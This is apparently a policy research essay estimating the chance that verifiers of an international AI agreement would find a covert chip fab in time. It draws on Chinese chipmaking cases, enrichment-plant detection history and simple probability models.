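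The same discovery was early if the milestone is an amount of AI computing power. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. At 60 percent of an H100 each, that is 120,000 H100-equivalents, so a count starting in January 2025 would pass 100,000 around November, about 39 months after the teardown. Including chips that SMIC made before 2025 would shorten this lead time, but it would probably still be years.

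SMIC gave that warning by accident, because it began with a small chip it could sell. A covert fab might also practise on small chips, but it would have no reason to sell them.

Taking a chip apart reveals its structures, materials and dimensions, but provides no way to identify the machines that made them, as Abt explained for TechInsights in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*. He expected SMIC's production capability to be very limited, but he inferred this from the difficulty of working without EUV rather than measured it.

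Outsiders also cannot see the yield because a company sells only the chips that work. The mining chip was also tiny, at 19.3 square millimetres. With two fatal defects per square centimetre, the simple yield formula gives a yield of 68 percent for a chip this size. For a Huawei AI chip of 660 square millimetres, it gives about two good chips in a million. Mining machines could therefore have been in good supply even if the process could make almost no working AI chips.

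Experts even disagreed about whether to call SMIC's process 7 nm. Jones (2022) noted in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* that the fins, the raised strips of silicon that form the transistors, were spaced more widely than in TSMC's 10 nm process, while two other key spacings matched it. TechInsights compared the chip with TSMC's 7 nm process and stood by its 7 nm label. If an agreement set its limits by process node, a similar dispute could delay verifiers when they needed to decide quickly.

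### The phone chip of 2023

Huawei's return to advanced phone chips surprised many people who already knew about the bitcoin chip. Rumours that it would use SMIC's process had reached the trade press by August 2023, according to eeNews Europe. The phone went on sale at the end of that month, and a teardown identified the 7 nm SMIC processor in early September. Since a wafer typically takes about three months to process, production must have started by May. The project was therefore detected no earlier than its first output.

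Learning how SMIC had made the chip took longer. In March 2024, six months after the teardown, Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed people, that SMIC had used American machines. Some of those people said SMIC had obtained the machines before the United States banned such sales in October 2022. A verifier would want this information early, because the source of the tools affects how easily a violator can expand.

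Counting finished products, such as Huawei's AI processors, can also overstate the output of Chinese fabs. In October 2024 researchers discovered that Taiwan's TSMC had made a key chip inside Huawei's Ascend 910B processor, although American rules had barred Huawei from using TSMC since 2020. The Chinese design company Sophgo had ordered nearly three million of these chips as if for its own products, according to the House Select Committee.

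SMIC's production volume is still in dispute, although the locations of its fabs and the processes they run have been known for years. The Nikkei report of February 2026 put China's entire advanced output below 20,000 wafers a month, less than half the capacity that SemiAnalysis had estimated for SMIC alone. The House Select Committee states that SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips "at production volume", while *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites a company figure of more than 100 million devices with Huawei's own processors since 2023. Some of the gap is probably due to definitions, since the committee may have meant chips more advanced than 7 nm. Even so, estimates for China's best-known chipmaker differ by a factor of two, and estimates for a hidden fab would be worse.

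### The EUV prototype

The project that most resembles a covert programme is an effort in Shenzhen to build an EUV lithography machine. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that Chinese scientists had built a prototype early that year with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

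The project had much tighter security than is known to have existed at the fabs. Recruits received identity cards in false names, and some recognised former ASML colleagues who were also working under aliases. Staff on sensitive teams had limited phone access, and managers kept teams apart so that few people knew the whole plan. Intermediary companies sometimes bought parts so that sellers would not know the real customer. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor, but it was indoors, where satellites could not photograph it.

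Some traces were still public. Two ASML employees in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. ASML's former head of light source technology had joined a Chinese state institute, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Another institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. These traces pointed to a serious effort, but none showed that a complete machine was running. In April 2025, after the prototype was finished, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a commercial machine, though analysts had made a similar judgement about the Lanzhou enrichment plant six months before it began producing.

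The EUV prototype came from a six-year government drive for self-sufficiency in chips. Public detection took 77 months if the EUV work began with the drive in about 2019, or roughly ten months counting from the prototype's completion. The lead time from public detection to a working chip is 30 months by the government's target and 54 months by the insiders' estimate.

Developments in 2026 have not settled how much warning that is. Ahn Jin-ho, a professor at Hanyang University, said in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that China could manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to have a mass-production machine within the next decade. In the autumn a Chinese start-up displayed a 15-watt EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair without switching it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that nobody can check the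 company's claims, and that a light source is only one part of the machine. In October the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian news report. His confirmation came about ten months after the Reuters story and did not cover the prototype's performance.

### Finding a building and judging its output

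The table gives delays and lead times in months. Several lead times end at a target date that the owner may miss, which would make the true lead time longer.

| Project | Start | First public report | Delay to first report | First output | Lead time from first report | Lead time from teardown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PXW fab | By March 2022 | October 2022 | 7 | 2025 (planned) | 33 | No known teardown |
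| Huawei's Guanlan fab | 2022 | May 2025 | 34 | By May 2025, or end of 2025 (planned) | 0 or less, or up to 8 | No known teardown |
| Huali 7 nm line | 2025 | March 2026 | 8 | End of 2026 (planned) | 9 | No known teardown |
| SMIC 7 nm process | Unknown | Mid-2020, by SMIC | Unknown | July 2021 | 12 | −12 |
| Huawei phone chip | Unknown | By August 2023 (rumours) | Unknown | By August 2023 | About 0 | 0 or less |
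| EUV prototype | About 2019 | December 2025 | 77 | 2028–30 (targets) | 30–54 | No chips yet |

Outsiders usually heard of a project before it produced anything, but they did not establish what process it could run until chips had shipped. A teardown requires a finished chip, so it can't give warning before the first output. It can give warning before larger-scale production, as it did with the mining chip, if the owner sells early samples and then takes years to increase production.

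Information about yield took even longer to emerge. The February 2025 report on the yield of Huawei's AI chips appeared 31 months after the teardown of the mining chip, and it relied on human sources rather than laboratory analysis. Verifiers who had found a fab but had no source inside it would have to decide whether to treat it as an emergency or a failure without knowing its yield.

Corporate records can connect a fab to its suppliers, and the suppliers' products put some limit on what the fab can do. A July 2026 Reuters report carried by Euronext said that China had begun producing its own immersion lithography machines, which are less advanced than EUV machines. Company and recruitment records showed that two of the firms involved shared an address in Shanghai. Such records don't show how well a fab's engineers are using the machines.

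### How a covert fab would differ

No treaty banned these projects, so most of their owners had little reason to hide the buildings. They registered companies, ordered foreign machines and built next to a city of millions. A state breaking an AI agreement would take more care, so the delays of seven to 34 months for the fabs in the table are too short to use as a guide. The EUV project better shows what a government can do when it wants secrecy, and its delay was more than twice as long as the longest of the fab delays.

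The lack of a treaty also made detection harder. China has many legal fabs, so another one is not suspicious in itself, and foreigners have no right to inspect it. American officials who want to check how a Chinese buyer is using a restricted machine need permission from the Chinese authorities. A visit can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security staff escort the visitors, according to a congressional letter that the House Select Committee quotes. Under an agreement with declared sites and regular inspections, recognising an undeclared site as a fab would be enough to establish a violation. This difference makes the recorded delays longer than they would be under such an agreement.

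The process was much easier to identify than a covert fab's would be, because MinerVa and Huawei sold their chips to anyone who wanted one. A violator would send its chips straight to a hidden data centre, and verifiers would probably never get one to take apart. Both teardown dates are therefore too optimistic as a guide to when verifiers would identify a covert fab's process. Recruitment is harder to avoid than selling chips, since even the EUV project had to approach foreign engineers, and people who knew about its recruits later talked to reporters.

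On the other hand, the table uses public dates, so it may overstate how long detection took. The American government apparently knew about PXW before Bloomberg did, and may have known about the Shenzhen prototype well before December 2025. Delays in secret detection could be months or years shorter than those in the table, but a verifier would benefit only if the intelligence service shared what it knew.

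As with enrichment plants, the list leaves out any project that nobody has found, so it understates how long detection takes. Detection may also have been unusually easy in China, because journalists, trade groups, investors and at least one government were watching its chip industry closely. A fab in a country that attracted less attention might go unnoticed for longer.

Export controls had already slowed several of the projects, and the United States tightened those controls after some of the discoveries. SMIC had to make 7 nm chips without EUV, and PXW lost legal access to much of the equipment it needed. The lead times are therefore longer than they would be for a violator that had stockpiled good tools before starting construction.

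## How likely verifiers are to find a covert fab in time

The case for expecting verifiers to find a covert fab in time has four premises:

1. Outsiders usually find hidden plants within a few years.
2. A new fab needs at least as long to make enough chips to matter.
3. A covert fab is no harder to find than an enrichment plant.
4. Verifiers of an AI agreement would search as hard as governments have searched for enrichment plants.

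If all four premises are true, verifiers have at least an even chance of finding the fab before it matters. They don't support a much stronger conclusion, because half of all plants take longer than the median to find.

### Testing the four premises

The first premise rests on the nine enrichment projects, whose median detection delay was 38 months by simple counting, or 61 months after allowing for unfinished searches. Plants that nobody has found would raise both figures, but there are probably not many, because few states could have built one and Western intelligence services eventually penetrated the Khan network, which supplied most of the known projects. "A few years" is still a fair description of the delay, but five years is a safer estimate than three.

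Whether the second premise holds depends on which median detection time is right. An experienced team with foreign tools would need about 47 months to build a fab on a new site and make 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is longer than the 38-month median but shorter than the 61-month one. Conversion is a bigger problem for the premise, because a team that converted an advanced fab to a process it already knew might need only 12 to 30 months and would probably finish before anyone noticed.

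To do this in secret, however, the state would need an advanced fab that verifiers didn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only a handful of suitable fabs exist. Inspectors would start with those, so a state that converted one would be cheating at a site they were already checking. An undeclared fab begun before the agreement is more worrying. If construction had started two years before the signing, verifiers would have only about 23 months left to find it, and they might not have been looking before then.

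The third premise has some obvious support. An enrichment plant can be as small as Fordow, while an advanced fab needs hundreds of machines, experienced engineers and a lot of money. Fox Business' *Huawei building secret chip network to dodge US sanctions* cites an estimate that Huawei had received $30 billion in government funding for its chip plants. Spending on that scale involves many people who might reveal the project.

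But fabs are harder to single out than enrichment plants, which are suspicious wherever they turn up. Hundreds of legal fabs exist, and from outside they look much like other large factories. Suppose verifiers screen 1,000 industrial sites, including one covert fab, with a method that flags 90 percent of fabs and 2 percent of other sites. They would probably flag the covert fab, but they would also flag about 20 innocent sites and have to investigate them all.

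A duty to declare every fab would reduce this problem, because any undeclared fab would then be a violation. The case for detection is weakest for a state that makes its own chipmaking tools, since it would place few of the foreign orders that exposed the Kahuta enrichment plant. China is the main candidate, although it has not yet put an EUV machine into production.

On the fourth premise, governments that signed an agreement because they feared AI would be strongly motivated to search. They could still search less after several quiet years, or put less pressure on an ally, as the United States did with Pakistan. Methods of spying are changing too. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but also produce a lot of disinformation and noise, so human sources will matter more. It adds that counterintelligence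 services could use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate, which would make those sources harder to meet.

Allison and Herzog conclude from their simulations of secret nuclear programmes that detection may no longer be enough unless governments also control the technologies that help states hide. Verifiers of an AI agreement would have a head start because the American government already watches Chinese chipmaking closely. But the Institute for Progress (IFP) still recommends that intelligence agencies develop independent ways of monitoring AI computing power.

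### The odds at a constant detection rate

To turn the premises into a probability, suppose that a facility not yet found has the same chance of discovery in every month. If the detection rate is h per year, the chance that the facility stays hidden for T years is exp(−hT). The chance that someone finds it within that time is therefore

1 − exp(−hT)

Half of all facilities are still hidden at the median delay, so the discovery rate h is ln(2) divided by the median. A median of three years gives h = ln(2)/3, or 0.231 per year, so a fab that is still hidden has about a 21 percent chance of being found in the next year. If the fab takes five years to matter, the chance of finding it first is 1 − exp(−1.155), or 69 percent. If verifiers need one of those years to confirm the finding and respond, they have four years to search, and the chance falls to 60 percent.

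The next table applies the formula to three fabs and treats 100,000 H100-equivalents as the output that matters. The converted fab takes 21 months to reach volume production, the middle of the range for a team that already knows the process. The new fabs take 45 months with foreign tools and 84 months without them. Each fab then needs about two more months to make that many chips.

The first figure in each cell is the chance of finding the fab before it reaches that output, and the second is the chance of finding it at least 12 months earlier. Twelve months is between the response times for Huali's 7 nm work (about two months) and Fordow (at least 17 months).

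| Median detection delay | Converted fab, 23 months | New fab with foreign tools, 47 months | New fab without foreign tools, 86 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 months (simple count) | 34% / 18% | 58% / 47% | 79% / 74% |
| 61 months (allowing for unfinished searches) | 23% / 12% | 41% / 33% | 62% / 57% |
| 120 months (a violator who hides about twice as well) | 12% / 6% | 24% / 18% | 39% / 35% |

Only two of the nine cases give verifiers a better than even chance of finding the fab with a year to respond. Both involve a state without foreign tools, and even those figures may be too high. Such a state would take longer to build its fab, but it would also leave fewer purchases for verifiers to trace, so the longest median detection time may be the best estimate for it. With that median, the chance of finding the fab in time is 35 percent.

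The historical data behind these figures are thin. Outsiders identified five of the nine enrichment projects through their own efforts, and the nine stayed hidden for a combined 42 years. Dividing five by 42 gives a detection rate of 0.12 per year, which implies a median delay of 70 months. At that rate, verifiers have a 37 percent chance of finding the 47-month fab before it matters.

The estimate rests on only five discoveries, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. If discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, the 95 percent range for their expected number is 1.6 to 11.7. The chance of finding the 47-month fab in time could then be anywhere from 14 to 66 percent, even if the nine projects were a fair sample. If two more enrichment plants have each stayed hidden for 20 years, the central estimate falls from 37 to 21 percent.

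By the same numbers, a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there is no fab. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a state has started a covert fab. They search for 47 months, with a 41 percent chance of finding a fab if there is one, and find nothing. The probability that there is a fab falls to 0.059/(0.059 + 0.9), or about 6 percent. If the fab does exist, it will have made 100,000 H100-equivalents by then.

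### If the detection rate changes

The detection rate could rise during the project. At first, most of the workers are builders, who may not know what the building is for. Later the owner has to bring in specialised machines and engineers, so more people learn the fab's purpose. But the rate could also fall, because satellites can photograph construction more easily than machines under a roof. If some states are more careful than others, the average rate for the fabs still hidden also falls over time, because verifiers tend to catch the careless states first.

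A single formula covers these possibilities:

1 − 2^(−(T/m)^k)

Here m is the median delay. With k = 1 the rate is constant, as before. With k = 2 it rises in proportion to the time since groundbreaking, and with k = 0.5 it is inversely proportional to the square root of that time. The table uses a median of 38 months and again gives the chance of finding the fab before it matters, then the chance of finding it with 12 months left to respond.

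| Detection rate | Converted fab, 23 months | New fab with foreign tools, 47 months | New fab without foreign tools, 86 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 34% / 18% | 58% / 47% | 79% / 74% |
| Rising | 22% / 6% | 65% / 44% | 97% / 93% |
| Falling | 42% / 31% | 54% / 49% | 65% / 62% |

A detection rate that rises over time makes verifiers almost certain to catch a slow project but helps much less with a faster one. They find the 47-month fab before it matters in 65 percent of cases, but often too late to respond. A falling rate would make them slightly more likely to find that fab early enough to respond.

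The data on enrichment plants fit a detection rate that falls over time somewhat better than one that rises. Three of the five successful searches ended within 30 months, while finding Kangson took nearly 16 years. But five searches are too few to establish the trend, and the rate for a fab could rise, since its purpose may become clearer as its tools arrive.

### Whether several methods are better than one

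Verifiers would probably combine satellite images, equipment records and informants. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an article about checking AI computation, argues that one mistake is enough to expose a cheater who needs to stay hidden. Verifiers can therefore add methods until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

The benefit of combining detection methods depends on whether they fail independently. If three methods each have a 30 percent chance of finding a fab in time and fail independently, the combined chance is 1 − 0.7^3, or 66 percent. But a state careful enough to defeat one method may defeat the others too. If half of all violators escape all three methods, and each method has an independent 60 percent chance against the other half, each still succeeds 30 percent of the time on average, but the combined chance is only 47 percent. If all three methods need the same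 clue, such as a foreign equipment order, the chance stays at 30 percent.

Detection methods can also work better together, as the exiles' tip and the satellite photographs did at Natanz. With satellite photographs alone, analysts might have taken years to single out the right building. A tip that seems weak can therefore be valuable if it shows verifiers where to look.

Ambiguous clues can delay an accusation, however. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that a technical mismatch may come from cheating, faulty hardware or faulty checking software, and that deterrence weakens if a state can plausibly blame a malfunction. An odd equipment purchase could also have an innocent explanation. Verifiers may want a second source before they accuse anyone, and the fab will keep operating while they look for one.

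Verifiers who missed the fab could still catch the violator by finding the data centre where the chips run. If they had a 41 percent chance of finding the fab and an independent 50 percent chance of finding the data centre in time, they would have about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one.

Large data centres are easier to recognise than fabs because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need an array of cooling towers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs roughly 10 megawatts of power. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size.

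A violator might respond by spreading its chips across smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in distributed training will let many data centres work as one. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents could use the same kind of chiller as a hotel or supermarket, but a violator with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 100 such sites. If verifiers had an independent 2 percent chance of finding each site, they would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one.

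### What published assessments claim

Most published assessments of covert fabs are judgements, and none of those described here models the search for one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become feasible only as AI systems need fewer chips, but they do not estimate how small a useful fab could be or how likely verifiers would be to find it.

A fab that made fewer chips would not be proportionally smaller. If 10,000 H100-equivalents were enough, a fab processing 500 wafers a month could make them in under three months at a yield of 44 percent. But even a small fab needs at least one of nearly every type of machine, and people who can run the whole process. This somewhat supports Koopmanschap and Barten's view that a covert fab would remain easier to find than the data centres that could use its chips.

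They conclude that the search for hidden data centres would fail before controls on fabs did. That is reassuring about fabs but not about the agreement as a whole. They acknowledge that their threshold for visible data centres, 10,000 H100-equivalents, comes from a single analysis using public data, and that they have studied deliberate concealment only a little. They cannot rule out that active concealment would hide data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

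Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Inspectors would count chips at declared sites or as they left known fabs, then keep track of them. This method would fail against a covert fab because inspectors would never count its chips. Scher and Thiergart also recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews, which could help test a state's claims about chip production.

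They think verifiers could check compliance with many AI agreements if governments had enough political will, but that most of the methods they describe need years of research first. Their feasibility estimates are rough judgements about methods that mostly don't exist yet, informed by earlier research and discussions with experts. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also describes workable approaches and expects early research to lower their cost.

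Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and list fab inspections among Harack's. Such inspections help only once inspectors know where a fab is. Six of the eight sets include satellite surveillance and five include protection for whistleblowers, but only two include export controls on chipmaking equipment. This is surprising, because foreign purchases gave the first useful clues about Kahuta and Libya.

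The AI Futures Project used a model to estimate how much computing power China could divert, but the estimate covers only chips hidden by the time a deal starts, not chips a secret fab would make later. Astral Codex Ten calls control of new chips "easy", because the few companies that design AI chips and the few factories that make them are in the United States, China or countries under their influence. This is a good argument about existing factories, but it assumes verifiers know about every factory.

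People discussing these plans online have offered bolder estimates:

- One commenter put the chance that espionage would expose a covert AI project at over 70 percent, assuming that the leading powers had already dismantled their chip industries.
- One of Plan A's developers thought that a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely come to light even without new technology such as reliable lie detectors, but was less confident about this than about detection with such technology.
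- A member of the MIRI team behind the draft agreement expected monitoring to cover effectively all newly made chips. He guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would still escape, for example because states hid them in advance, and admitted that nobody knows.

These are informal guesses, and none includes a date by which the fab would be found. If the median delay is 61 months, the chance of discovery takes 106 months to reach 70 percent. By then, a new fab with foreign tools would have been in volume production for about five years. So even if verifiers would probably find a covert fab eventually, they might not find it in time.

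### What would improve the odds most

The baseline for comparing possible improvements is the new fab with foreign tools, with a median detection delay of 61 months and a response time of 12 months. In this case, verifiers have a 33 percent chance of finding the fab in time to stop it.

| Change | Chance of finding the fab in time to respond |
|---|---|
| No change | 33% |
| Response time falls from 12 months to 3 | 39% |
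| Detection rate doubles | 55% |
| Violator has to build without foreign tools | 57% |
| Detection rate doubles and violator has no foreign tools | 81% |

Controls on chipmaking equipment look the most promising because they could slow the violator and increase the chance of discovery. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking this equipment alongside chips. If verifiers knew where every advanced lithography machine was, a missing one would be an early warning, possibly before construction started. The controls would have to begin before states could stockpile tools, and they would be much less effective against a state that could make its own tools.

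Informants could raise the detection rate even if a fab buys nothing from abroad. A fab needs experienced engineers, and the Shenzhen EUV project showed how hard it is to recruit them in secret. An agreement could protect people who report violations and give inspectors the right to interview chip workers. These measures would be most useful against a state with its own toolmakers, because inspectors would learn less from equipment records there.

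Verifiers also need sources of information that would remain available in a crisis. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors shows how quickly a state can end the access it has granted, so national intelligence agencies would need ways to search without the state's cooperation. Inspectors would still need the legal right to visit a suspicious building promptly, since a tip is of little use if the owner has months to remove the machines.

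Faster responses add only six percentage points in this example, but they may be the cheapest improvement, since governments could agree in advance on what evidence they would need and how they would respond. For the converted fab, which leaves much less time, cutting the response time from 12 months to three would raise the chance of finding it in time from 12 to 20 percent.

Verifiers can deter a state from building a covert fab without being certain of finding it. If the state weighed only expected gains and losses and had a 33 percent chance of being stopped, the penalty would have to be about twice the gain from success to deter it. At 55 percent, a penalty slightly smaller than the gain would be enough. But a state that expected AI to give it a lasting military advantage might not be deterred by any penalty, especially if it doubted that other governments would impose one.
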